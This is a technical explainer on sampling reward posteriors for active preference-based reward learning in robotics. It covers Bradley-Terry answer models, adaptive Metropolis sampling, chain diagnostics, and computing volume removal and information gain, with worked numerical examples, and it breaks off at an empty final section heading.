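# Sampling reward posteriors for active preference queries in robotics

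## What is a reward posterior, and why is it represented by samples?

Active preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for learning what a person wants a robot to do. The robot shows the person two ways of carrying out a task, and the person says which is better. An algorithm then uses the answer to update its estimate of the person's reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a score. The methods are called "active" because the algorithm computes which two behaviours would be most useful to compare next.

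Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, gave the method the form that much of the later robotics work follows. They ask people to compare motions because some motions are hard to demonstrate, such as those of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and because people struggle to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves. Comparisons are easier to give, but each one provides at most one bit of information, according to Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) in *APReL*, which describes a software library for these methods. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 candidate reward functions, and far fewer if the questions are badly chosen. To choose good questions, the algorithm has to keep track of which reward functions are still plausible. It does this with the reward posterior, which is a probability distribution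 over reward functions, given some starting assumptions and all the answers so far.

### Trajectories, features and queries

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one behaviour from start to finish. Designers reduce it to a few numbers called features. For a self-driving car, a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab suggests the car's alignment with the road and the lane, its speed, and its distance to the closest other car. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a seven-jointed Jaco arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The four features are the gripper's horizontal distance to the laptop, its horizontal distance to the person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Summing each feature over the motion's 21 waypoints gives four numbers, which form the feature vector Φ(ξ).

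The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

The vector w holds one reward weight for each feature. A large positive weight on distance to the person means that the person wants the robot to keep well away, while a negative weight on a feature means that the person wants less of it. The algorithm is given Φ and has to learn w.

As Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a feature can be any function of the whole trajectory, so a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it looks. For example, a feature can be the smallest distance to another car during a drive, which is not a sum over time steps. The linear form still rules out some preferences. In Bıyık's mini-golf task, the robot can hit the ball anywhere within a region, but the best shot under a linear reward always lies near one of the region's corners, so the model cannot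 represent a player whose favourite target is in the middle.

A query presents two trajectories, ξ_A and ξ_B, whose feature vectors differ by ψ = Φ(ξ_A) − Φ(ξ_B). A person with reward weights w scores the first trajectory higher exactly when w·ψ is positive, so the answer depends on the trajectories only through ψ. In the space of reward weights, ψ defines a plane through the origin, and an error-free answer would rule out all weights on one side of it.

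### The unit ball and the answer model

Planes through the origin constrain the direction of w but not its length. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) note that w and any positive multiple of w produce the same preferences, so they keep w inside the unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most one. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) impose the same bound in *CRED*. The bound also allows a uniform prior to be a valid probability distribution, which it cannot be over all of space.

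People do not answer without error, least of all when two options are nearly equal. The usual description of their errors is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first trajectory | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

When w·ψ is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either trajectory. When it is 2, they pick the first 88 per cent of the time, and when it is 5, more than 99 per cent. If I = +1 means the person picked the first trajectory and I = −1 means they picked the second, the probability of answer I is 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ)).

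Under this model the length of w does matter, which slightly complicates the argument for the unit ball. Take ψ = (2,0). A person with weights (1,0) chooses the first trajectory with probability 0.881, and one with weights (0.5,0) chooses it with probability 0.731. They have the same preferences, but the second person is less consistent. The ball therefore limits how consistent a person can be, but leaves some ambiguity about the length of w within that limit. Many implementations add a separate constant that multiplies the reward and sets the noise level, which Bıyık calls the rationality coefficient. The units of the features have the same effect. If an engineer measured distance in centimetres instead of metres, that component of ψ would be a hundred times larger, and the model would assume the person almost never makes mistakes about distance. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and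 colleagues, 2019) guards against this by rescaling every feature to unit variance under random actions.

The bound also means that increasing some weights can force others to shrink. In one set of simulations by Merker and colleagues, a simulated person answered queries based only on the features that earlier teaching had neglected. As answers accumulated, the estimated weights on those features grew, and the weights on the well-taught features had to shrink to stay within the ball, even though the answers gave no evidence for lowering them.

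### From answers to a posterior

Bayes' rule combines a prior p(w) with the answers. After n queries with feature differences ψ₁, …, ψₙ and answers I₁, …, Iₙ, the reward posterior is

p(w | I₁, …, Iₙ) = (1/Z) · p(w) · ∏ᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−Iᵢ w·ψᵢ))

The product rests on the assumption that each answer depends only on the current query and w. A person who grows tired or changes their mind halfway through violates this assumption. Tung and colleagues use a uniform prior over the ball in all their experiments, while other work builds the prior from demonstrations of the task.

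For any particular w, the part of the formula after 1/Z is trivial to compute. The trouble is Z, the normalising constant that makes the whole distribution integrate to one:

Z = ∫ p(w) · ∏ᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−Iᵢ w·ψᵢ)) dw, taken over the unit ball

With a uniform prior and a single answer, Z is exactly one half by symmetry, because for every w in the ball, −w is also in the ball, and the probabilities of the answer under w and −w add up to one. A second answer generally breaks this symmetry. Multiplying out the n denominators then produces a sum of 2ⁿ exponentials, more than a million after 20 answers, and Z is the integral of the reciprocal of that sum. This integral has no general formula. The posterior also does not belong to a standard family, such as the Gaussians, so one cannot avoid the integral by updating a mean and variance after each answer.

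With a linear reward and a uniform prior, the posterior over w cannot have separate peaks, because the logarithm of every Bradley-Terry factor is a concave function of w and sums of concave functions are concave. Sadigh and colleagues likewise work with a log-concave distribution. Tung and colleagues justify sampling on the ground that the distribution can have an arbitrary shape, which is too strong for this case. Even so, the posterior's mean, its spread and the probability of the next answer are all integrals that have to be approximated.

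### Why a grid fails and what samples give instead

A grid approximation computes the unnormalised posterior at regularly spaced points and replaces each integral with a sum, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of features. At 20 values per axis, two features take 400 points, which works well, and four take 160,000. The coffee task has eight features, counting the four distractor objects on the table (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), so its grid has 25.6 billion points. Only about 1.6 per cent of those lie inside the unit ball, but that is still some 400 million.

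With a grid, the algorithm has to evaluate every grid point for each question it considers. Bıyık and Sadigh choose their queries from a pool of 500,000 candidate pairs of trajectories. Scoring that pool against 400 million grid points would take 2 × 10¹⁴ evaluations of the answer model for one round of questions. They use 1,000 samples instead, which reduces the number to 5 × 10⁸. A grid also spreads its points evenly, but after a dozen answers the posterior may occupy only a small part of the ball. Most evaluations would then go to weight vectors that the answers have already made implausible.

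Samples are weight vectors w₁, …, w_M that fall more densely where the posterior is higher. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can draw them without computing the normalizing constant Z, because they use only ratios of the posterior density at two points, and Z cancels from each ratio.

With samples, each integral becomes an average. The mean of the samples is the usual estimate of the person's reward weights, and their spread measures the remaining uncertainty. If all 1,000 samples put a similar weight on speed, further questions about speed would reveal little. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the samples predicts how the person will answer a new query, and similar averages give the volume removal and information gain scores used to rank candidate queries. Each sample is also a complete reward function that a motion planner can optimise. To construct queries, Tung and colleagues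 draw samples, keep a subset that point in very different directions, plan the best trajectory for each, and look for the most informative pair among those trajectories.

The accuracy of such averages depends on the number of samples and not directly on the number of features. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of a predicted probability is at most 0.016; with 100 it is at most 0.05. Successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated, so the real error is larger for the same number of draws. Drawing the samples also gets harder as the number of features grows. Bıyık says that Bayesian learning of this kind becomes infeasible as the number of parameters increases, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes the earlier sampling-based work on information gain as restricted to low-dimensional models, such as linear ones.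 Sampling extends the method from two or three features to perhaps a dozen or two, but does not by itself extend it to a neural network.

One could also fit a Gaussian to the posterior and store only its mean and covariance. Merker and colleagues tested this on a posterior they had derived from demonstrations, and the Gaussian version recovered less reward than the version that kept the original distribution. This is only one comparison in two simulated tasks, but it suggests that the details of the posterior's shape lost in the Gaussian fit are somewhat useful for learning.

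### The loop

Put together, active preference learning repeats four steps:

1. Draw M samples from the current posterior.
2. Score the candidate queries with those samples and take the best one.
3. Show the person the two trajectories and record the answer.
4. Multiply the posterior by the Bradley-Terry factor for that answer, and return to step 1.

Merker and colleagues ran the loop live with 12 participants. Each participant answered ten queries per task, and the computer drew new samples after every answer. The person has to wait while the computer samples and searches. Bıyık and Sadigh shortened the wait by generating ten queries at a time, but this required more queries overall because an answer could influence only the next batch.

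Step 2 considers only the next question. Ideally, the algorithm would plan the whole series, including what to ask after each possible answer. For ten two-way questions, such a plan contains 1,023 choices, one for every possible history of answers, and each choice is made from the entire pool of candidates. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore choose greedily, picking the query that looks best now.

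In theory, the loss from greedy selection is bounded. Bıyık and Sadigh cite a result from the 2017 paper that greedy selection rules out at least 1 − ε times as much of the posterior as the best adaptive strategy if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To guarantee 95 per cent as much, it needs about three times as many questions. Bıyık and Sadigh extend the result to batches, and Bıyık and colleagues prove a similar one for information gain, but both explicitly ignore the error from using samples. The guarantees therefore apply to an algorithm with perfect access to the posterior and don't indicate how many samples a real one needs.

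### A posterior with four samples

Suppose a driving task has two features, the car's distance from other traffic and the car's speed. The posterior consists of four equally likely samples, each a weight vector of length one. The query shows two trajectories with the same speed, but the first keeps two more units of distance, so the difference in their features is ψ = (2,0).

| Reward weights w | What this person wants | w·ψ | Probability of choosing the first trajectory |
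|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | distance only | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | distance, and some speed | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| (0, 1) | speed only | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | speed, and closeness to other cars | −1.2 | 0.231 |

The mean of the four vectors is (0.3, 0.6). As a single estimate, it describes someone who cares mostly about speed and a little about distance. The standard deviation is 0.64 for the distance weight and 0.37 for the speed weight, so the samples vary more in the distance weight, which is the only weight this query tests. Averaging the last column gives a probability of 0.611 that the person will choose the first trajectory, while putting the mean vector into the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.646. The two probabilities differ because the formula is nonlinear in w, and only the average over samples accounts for their spread.

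## How does a Metropolis sampler draw reward weights?

The driving example took its four weight vectors as given. In practice, a Metropolis sampler can generate them by a random walk through the unit ball that spends more time where the posterior is higher. The walk can start anywhere in the ball. As Saksman and Vihola (2010), in *On the ergodicity of the adaptive Metropolis algorithm on unbounded domains*, define it, it then repeats two operations:

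1. Add a random vector u to the current point w to get a proposal, w′ = w + u. The distribution of u has to be symmetric, so that a step and its reverse are equally likely. A Gaussian with mean zero is a common choice.
2. Compute the ratio of the posterior densities, r = p(w′)/p(w). Move to w′ with probability min(1, r), and otherwise stay at w. Either way, record the current position as the next entry in the chain.

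The sampler always accepts a move to a point with higher density and sometimes accepts a move to one with lower density. The normalising constant Z cancels from the acceptance ratio r.

### One step in the driving example

Suppose the person answers the query ψ = (2,0) by choosing the first trajectory, the one that keeps more distance from traffic. With a uniform prior, the posterior density at w is proportional to the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer. The sampler is at (0.8, 0.6), where this probability is 0.832, and proposes a move to (0, 1), where it is 0.5. The ratio is 0.5/0.832, or about 0.60. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if the number is below 0.60. If the number is 0.75, the sampler stays, and (0.8, 0.6) enters the chain a second time. These repeats must be kept because they help give points with higher density more influence.

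The probability of 0.60 is right because it keeps walkers distributed in proportion to the density. With 832 walkers at (0.8, 0.6) and 500 at (0, 1), the numbers are in proportion to the two densities. If each walker proposes to move to the other point, all 500 at (0, 1) move, because the density is higher at (0.8, 0.6). About 60 per cent of the 832, which is also 500, move the other way, so the numbers at the two points stay the same. This balance holds for every pair of points in the ball, so once the walkers are distributed according to the posterior, they stay that way.

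A second answer adds another factor to the ratio. Suppose the next query has ψ = (0, 1) and the person picks the faster trajectory. The probability of that answer is 0.731 with weights (0, 1) and 0.646 with weights (0.8, 0.6), so the ratio becomes (0.5 × 0.731)/(0.832 × 0.646), or 0.68. With many answers these products become very small, so programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

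The prior is zero outside the unit ball. If the sampler proposes (0.9, 0.7), whose length is 1.14, the ratio is zero, so the sampler rejects the move and records its current position again. Redrawing proposals until one falls inside the ball would bias the samples. Near the surface, about half of all small steps lead outside, and redrawing them makes the sampler leave that region too often, so the chain has roughly half the correct density there. This error matters more as the number of features grows, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. With the eight features of the coffee task, 57 per cent of the volume lies within 0.1 of the surface.

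### Burn-in and thinning

The early part of the chain depends on where it started, so users discard it as burn-in. They may also thin the rest by keeping only every k-th position. In an example from the documentation for MathWorks' sampling function *mhsample*, the function discards the first 100 draws and then keeps one in four, so 1,000 samples take 4,100 steps.

Correlation between successive positions can make averages much less accurate. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring positions and shrinks by the same factor with every further step, an average over 1,000 consecutive positions is about as accurate as one over 53 independent samples. Keeping every fourth position leaves 250, which give about the same accuracy as 52 independent samples.

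Thinning therefore loses almost no accuracy in this case, though it can't add any. It reduces the computation in the rest of the loop, since the algorithm evaluates every retained sample against every candidate query. With 250 samples instead of 1,000, scoring a pool of 500,000 candidates takes 125 million evaluations per round instead of 500 million.

### Adapting the proposal

The spread of the Gaussian determines how well the sampler explores the posterior. If the steps are too large, most proposals land outside the ball or where the posterior is low, and the chain rarely moves. If the steps are too small, the sampler accepts nearly every proposal but explores slowly, because a random walk needs about a hundred steps to travel ten step lengths.

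A single step size may not suit every weight. Suppose the answers have narrowed the distance weight to a standard deviation of 0.05 but left the speed weight with a standard deviation of 0.4. This could happen if most queries compared trajectories with similar speeds. A Gaussian with the same spread in both directions has to propose steps of around 0.05, or the sampler will reject most of them. Crossing the typical range of the speed weight then takes about (0.4/0.05)², or 64, steps.

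Saksman and Vihola note that users have commonly chosen the proposal by making trial runs. The adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which Haario, Saksman and Tamminen introduced in 2001, instead adjusts the Gaussian during the run, using the chain's own history. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, and Bıyık and Sadigh both use it to sample reward weights. In its standard form, after an initial period with a fixed Gaussian, the proposal covariance at step n is

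Cₙ = (2.4²/d) · [Cov(w₀, …, wₙ₋₁) + εI]

where d is the number of features, Cov is the sample covariance of the positions so far, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The ε term keeps the proposal from becoming completely flat in some direction, which would trap the chain in a plane. In the example above, the proposal's standard deviation would settle at about 0.085 for the distance weight and 0.68 for the speed weight. The chain could then cross the wide direction in a few accepted steps while still taking small steps in the narrow one. If the posterior is narrow in some combination of features, such as distance plus speed, the covariance captures that too.

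The standard convergence proofs assume that a Metropolis chain chooses its next move using only its current position. An adaptive chain also uses its past, so those proofs don't apply to it directly. Saksman and Vihola warn that careless adaptation can stop the averages from converging to the correct values, however long the chain runs.

*Bayesian computation* (2015), a review of sampling methods, gives two conditions that together guarantee convergence. The first is diminishing adaptation, meaning that changes to the sampler's transition rule shrink towards zero. The covariance formula is designed to behave this way, because one more position hardly changes the covariance of the thousands before it. The second is containment, which roughly means that the number of further steps needed to get close to the posterior if adaptation stopped does not grow without limit as the run continues. Neither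 condition is necessary. *Adaptive Metropolis Algorithm Using Variational Bayesian Adaptive Kalman Filter* (2013) notes that some valid samplers lack these properties, and *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) proves convergence under a weaker version of diminishing adaptation.

Reward weights are an easy case for this theory because they lie in the unit ball, which is compact (closed and bounded). According to Saksman and Vihola, the 2001 paper already proved that averages of bounded functions converge when the algorithm runs on a compact set. The functions averaged here, such as the reward weights and the predicted answer probabilities, are bounded.

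The result does not establish how accurate a chain of a few thousand steps will be. A more cautious option is to adapt the covariance only during burn-in and then freeze it. The chain is then an ordinary Metropolis chain, and the standard theory applies.

### Why there are no separate peaks

A random walk can get stuck if the posterior has several peaks with low-density regions between them. The posterior for a linear reward with a uniform prior has no such peaks, because each Bradley-Terry factor has a concave logarithm. Let z = I w·ψ, which is positive when w agrees with the person's answer and negative when it does not. The logarithm of the factor is −log(1 + exp(−z)). Its slope, 1/(1 + exp(z)), falls as z rises, so the logarithm is concave in z. It is also concave in w, because z is linear in w.

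The log-posterior is the sum of one such term per answer, plus the log-prior. The prior is uniform, so its logarithm is constant inside the ball and minus infinity outside. The log-prior is also concave, because the ball is convex. The log-posterior is therefore concave, and a density whose logarithm is concave is called log-concave.

A log-concave density never drops below the lower of its two endpoint values along a straight line between any two weight vectors, so the chain has no valley to cross. The posterior can still be long and thin, which slows a walk whose proposals aren't adapted to that shape. Separate peaks can occur when the reward is a neural network or when the answers come from several people with different preferences.

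### The surrogate likelihood

Sadigh starts the chain at the posterior's mode, its highest point, so that it does not begin in an implausible region. Finding the mode under the Bradley-Terry model takes a convex optimisation. To avoid this, she replaces the Bradley-Terry factor with a similar function:

f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

Bıyık and Sadigh use the same surrogate to speed up sampling. It leaves the density unchanged for weight vectors that agree with the answer and multiplies the density of the others by exp(I w·ψ), which is less than one. (The pseudocode in Sadigh's thesis places I outside the exponential, which would produce a negative density when I = −1. The equation in the text is the correct one.)

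The logarithm of the surrogate is min(0, z), the lower of two straight lines, so the surrogate is log-concave too. Every surrogate factor reaches its maximum of one at w = 0. With a uniform prior, zero is therefore a mode whatever the answers were, and the chain can start there without any optimisation. The logarithm also takes slightly less computation because it contains no exponential.

The surrogate does change the posterior. For the query ψ = (2,0) and the answer I = +1, the two functions give these values:

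| Reward weights w | w·ψ | Bradley-Terry | Surrogate | Surrogate divided by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1.14 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 1.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 | 0.231 | 0.301 | 1.30 |

This sampler always accepts the move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), which the Bradley-Terry sampler accepts 60 per cent of the time. The last column equals 1 + exp(−|z|), so it lies between one and two, and it is largest for people who would be indifferent between the two trajectories. Each answer therefore overstates the density of weight vectors near the query's dividing plane, relative to distant ones, by a factor of up to two. These factors multiply over a series of answers, and an active learner tends to choose queries whose planes cut through the middle of the posterior.

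The surrogate also discards evidence that the person answers consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer is more likely with weights (1, 0) than with (0.5, 0), which describes a less consistent person, but the surrogate gives both vectors a density of one. Lengthening w can lower a surrogate factor but never raise it, so the surrogate is biased towards short vectors.

Integrating over the whole disc measures the effect for a single answer. The posterior mean of the distance weight is 0.216 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.187 with the surrogate, and the probability that the weight is positive falls from 0.69 to 0.67. The differences are small, and both posterior means point in the same direction. Bıyık and Sadigh score their simulations by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true reward weights, which does not depend on their lengths.

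The bound on greedy query selection assumes exact Bradley-Terry updates, and Bıyık and Sadigh state that their proof ignores the approximation error. The surrogate's values for the two possible answers add up to more than one, so it also cannot be used to predict answers.

The surrogate's speed gain seems too small to justify using it when there are only a few features. A convex optimisation over half a dozen variables is quick, and a Bradley-Terry chain can also start at zero and rely on burn-in to reach plausible weights. Both versions need some burn-in because a mode is not a typical sample. With eight features, only 0.4 per cent of the ball's volume lies within half a unit of the centre. The exact likelihood is the better default unless profiling shows that the surrogate saves a useful amount of time.

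### What the chain costs

For each proposal, the sampler computes w′·ψ for every past answer. After n answers, each step therefore takes n evaluations of the answer model, each with a dot product over d features. The sampler reuses the density at the current point from an earlier step.

Each of the ten participants in Bıyık and Sadigh's user study answered 150 queries. A 4,100-step chain run after 150 answers takes 615,000 evaluations. Each new answer changes the posterior, so the non-batch method runs the sampler again after every query. The total over N answers is 4,100 × N(N + 1)/2, or 46 million evaluations for 150 answers. Doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the total. With batches of ten, the chain runs only 15 times and the total falls to 4.9 million. Reweighting the old samples after each answer takes even less computation, but it has other problems.

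These totals are small compared with the 500 million evaluations needed to score one pool of queries with 1,000 samples. But a computer can score the queries in parallel, while each step of a Markov chain depends on the previous one. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that the sampling runs for successive queries cannot be done in parallel either, because each run depends on the latest answer.

The reported timings give a rough idea of how much of the wait is due to the sampler. Generating queries one at a time took an average of 79 seconds per query in the driving task and 189 seconds in a simulated swimming task. Generating them in batches of ten took an average of about 4 to 6 seconds per query in all five tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-at-a-time method because it searched a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch methods chose from trajectories sampled in advance.

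Still, each batch should include one run of the sampler, so ten times the batch average is an approximate upper limit on how long a run took. For swimming this limit is 38 seconds, or 20 per cent of the one-at-a-time figure. The limit is 40 per cent or less in four of the five tasks, and about two thirds in driving. So the search for the query seems to have taken longer than the sampling in most of these tasks.

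### Checking a chain

A chain produces samples even if it has not run for long enough, so users need to check it. The simplest check is the acceptance rate, the fraction of proposals that the chain accepts. Common advice is to aim for between about a quarter and a half, and towards the lower end when there are many features. A rate of 95 per cent usually means that the steps are too small, and a rate of 2 per cent means that the chain hardly ever moves. A reasonable rate does not prove that the chain works, though. In the example with one narrow and one wide direction, a chain that proposes small steps from a round Gaussian can have a good acceptance rate and still explore the speed weight slowly.

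Autocorrelation shows this problem more directly. It is the correlation ρₖ between positions k steps apart, calculated separately for each reward weight. If ρₖ falls slowly as k grows, the samples contain much less information than the same number of independent samples would. Dividing the number of samples by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) estimates how many independent samples they are equivalent to. This formula gave the earlier estimate of 53 independent samples for 1,000 positions. With 53 independent samples, the standard error of a predicted answer probability can be as high as 0.069, compared with 0.016 for 1,000.

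Both measures can look fine even when a chain has not yet reached part of the posterior. A further check is to run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare them. The usual statistic, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and values close to one indicate agreement. A log-concave posterior has no separate peaks, so disagreement means that the chains are too short or their proposals are poorly scaled, and running them for longer will help.

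For query selection, chains can also be compared on the quantity the robot will use, such as the probability that the person will choose the first trajectory. If four chains give probabilities of 0.45, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.68, the ranking of candidate queries probably depends on sampling noise. Running several chains in parallel can also shorten the wait. Four chains that each keep 250 samples take 1,100 steps each, while a single chain that keeps 1,000 samples with the same burn-in and thinning takes 4,100.

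The running example can be used to test the code. After the single answer, the sampled weights should have a mean close to 0.216 for distance and close to zero for speed.

### Hit-and-run and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Sadigh notes that algorithms can sample log-concave densities in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows as a power of the number of features, whereas the time needed for a grid grows exponentially. Hit-and-run is one algorithm with such a guarantee. It picks a random direction, takes the line through the current point in that direction, and draws the next point from the posterior restricted to the part of the line inside the ball. Sadigh nonetheless uses adaptive Metropolis in practice.

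For example, the line through (0, 0.5) in the direction of the distance weight leaves the ball where that weight is −0.866 and 0.866. After the single answer in favour of distance, the new point has a positive distance weight with probability 0.69. Hit-and-run has no step size to tune, and it rejects no points if the draw along the line is exact. It can still be slow when the posterior is long and thin, because most random directions cross it the short way.

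Along any line, the logarithm of the surrogate likelihood consists of straight segments, with at most one bend for each past answer. The density is therefore exponential on each segment, and a program can sample from it exactly using a simple formula, whereas the Bradley-Terry model needs a numerical method for this draw.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log-posterior to make longer moves. It treats w as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that is low where the posterior is high. At each iteration it gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for simulation error. The no-U-turn rule stops the path when it begins to double back, so the user doesn't have to choose its length. For Bradley-Terry answers the gradient is simple, but it doesn't account for the edge of the unit ball. The sampler has to reflect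 or reject any path that crosses the edge, unless the programmer switches to coordinates without a boundary.

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with this rule for a related problem. Their algorithm infers rewards in small grid worlds from demonstrations and chooses where the next demonstration should start. In each round, they run the sampler from scratch on all the demonstrations so far. The sampler sets its step size automatically during 100 warm-up steps, then collects 200 samples. They generally thin these to 50 to reduce autocorrelation.

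Sampling took about 20 seconds per round, and choosing the next starting point took 6 to 7 seconds. The sampler accounted for roughly three quarters of the computing time, whereas sampling took the smaller share in most of Bıyık and Sadigh's tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that computing the probability of a demonstration requires solving a planning problem to find the best available action in each state, while the probability of a preference answer requires only the product w·ψ. Bajgar and colleagues also tried variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for active learning.

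For a linear reward with up to about a dozen features, adaptive Metropolis is probably sufficient. Each step takes little compute and no gradients, and hard boundaries cause no special difficulty. The case for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is stronger with more features, because the 2.4²/d factor shortens random-walk steps. A chain with 16 features needs roughly four times as many steps per independent sample as a chain with four.

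### The sampler in APReL

The APReL library by Bıyık and colleagues includes this kind of posterior as a ready-made component called a sampling-based belief. This belief relies on a model of how people respond. Users can replace the belief with another type, such as a Gaussian process.

The response model can also be replaced. Besides choices between two trajectories, the library accepts "About Equal" as an answer, a choice of the best among several trajectories, and full rankings. A Metropolis sampler handles all of these with the same code because it needs only the probability of each answer given w. Demonstrations can also be included in the prior, but some ways of modelling them introduce a normalising constant that depends on w and does not cancel from the acceptance ratio.

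Users can choose which parameters of the response model to learn and which to fix. If they learn the rationality coefficient along with the reward weights, the argument for log-concavity no longer holds, because the answer probability depends on the product of two unknowns. Running several chains is then more important.

The APReL paper does not name the Markov chain method or give the number of samples, the burn-in or the thinning factor. Researchers who report results from APReL should therefore state these settings, since a chain that is too short can make a good query objective look worse than it is.

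## How are volume removal and information gain computed from the samples?

Once the chain has produced M samples, the algorithm scores every candidate query. For each sample wᵢ, it first computes pᵢ, the Bradley-Terry probability that a person with reward weights wᵢ picks the first trajectory. The average of these M probabilities, p̄, is the predicted probability that the user will pick it.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, volume removal depends only on p̄. Information gain also depends on how far the individual pᵢ lie from p̄, which accounts for most of the differences between the two objectives.

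### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose their queries by the volume each one removes from the space of possible reward functions, where "volume" means posterior mass before normalisation. Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each w by the probability of the answer given w, which is at most one, so the total mass falls with every answer. If the person picks the first trajectory, sample i keeps a fraction pᵢ of its mass, and the average loss across samples is 1 − p̄. If the person picks the second, the average loss is p̄.

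Bıyık and Sadigh score a query by the smaller of these two losses, which is the volume that it removes whatever the person says:

V = min{ (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − P(I = +1 | wᵢ)), (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − P(I = −1 | wᵢ)) }

In the driving example, p̄ is 0.611 for the query ψ = (2,0), so V is 0.389.

Bıyık and colleagues use the expected loss instead of the smaller loss. They weight the loss from each answer by its probability, which gives 2p̄(1 − p̄), or 0.475 in the example. For a query with K possible answers, the expected loss is one minus the sum of the squared average probabilities. With two answers, both versions are largest when p̄ is one half and fall on either side, so they rank the candidates in the same order. Either way, volume removal under the Bradley-Terry model selects the query whose answer is hardest to predict.

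### Information gain

Information gain is the mutual information between the answer and the reward weights. It measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the reward posterior, where entropy is a measure of uncertainty in bits:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

This form is awkward to compute, because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on its normalised density and therefore on Z. The appendix to Bıyık and colleagues removes the problem with Bayes' rule. For any w and any answer,

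log P(w | answer) − log P(w) = log P(answer | w) − log P(answer)

The left side contains the posterior densities, while the right side contains only answer probabilities, which the samples provide. Averaging over both w and the answer gives

gain = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. It is one bit for an even chance and zero for a certain answer. The score is thus the entropy of the averaged answer minus the average entropy of the answers.

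For ψ = (2,0), the entropy of the averaged answer is 0.964 bits. The entropies of the four sampled people's answers are 0.527, 0.653, 1 and 0.781 bits, which average 0.740, so the information gain is 0.224 bits.

With only four candidates for w, the original definition is easy to compute too. Four equally likely vectors have an entropy of 2 bits. The entropy falls to 1.85 bits if the person picks the first trajectory and to 1.66 bits if they pick the second. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 1.776 bits, so the information gain is 0.224 bits.

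### Weighted particles

Some methods keep the old samples after a new answer and attach an importance weight aᵢ to each one, which says how much it counts. The pair of a sample and its importance weight is a particle. If the importance weights sum to one, they replace 1/M in every average:

- p̄ = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ
- V = min(p̄, 1 − p̄)
- gain = H(Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ) − Σᵢ aᵢH(pᵢ)

Suppose the person picks the first trajectory in the driving example. The importance weights become proportional to 0.881, 0.832, 0.500 and 0.231, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.360, 0.340, 0.205 and 0.095. If the robot showed the same pair again, p̄ would be 0.725, the volume removed 0.275 and the gain 0.158 bits.

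A repeated question still has a positive gain because the model treats the two answers as independent draws given w. A real person would probably give the same answer again, so the true gain is lower. The formulas also assume that enough particles have some importance weight, which stops being true after a long series of answers.

### Why one set of samples is enough

The rearranged formula for information gain uses the same M samples to compute the probability of each answer to every candidate query. Each query has a finite list of answers, so the algorithm can go through them one by one. Computing information gain directly from its definition would instead require the entropy of the posterior after each possible answer to each candidate. With 500,000 candidates and two answers per query, that would mean a million hypothetical posteriors, each with its own Markov chain.

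The number of evaluations is M times the number of candidates, which gives the earlier total of 500 million. Bıyık and colleagues note that the two objectives have the same order of computational complexity. One matrix product between the samples and the feature differences gives every w·ψ. The result takes up 4 gigabytes in double precision, so it makes sense to process the candidates in blocks.

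Richer kinds of feedback can still have a finite number of possible answers. Bıyık also studies a slider on which the person marks how strongly they prefer one trajectory. The slider moves in steps, and a step of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 gives 21 possible answers. If the answers were continuous, the sum over answers would become an integral, which needs a further approximation.

The shortcut is less effective when the answer model has unknown parameters, such as the person's consistency, and the robot only needs to learn w. The method in the appendix to Bıyık and colleagues then requires M samples of w for each sampled value of the other parameters. Their alternative takes less computation. It has the robot learn the extra parameters too, so a single set of M joint samples is enough, but the robot will use some questions to learn parameters it doesn't need.

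### Bias from too few samples

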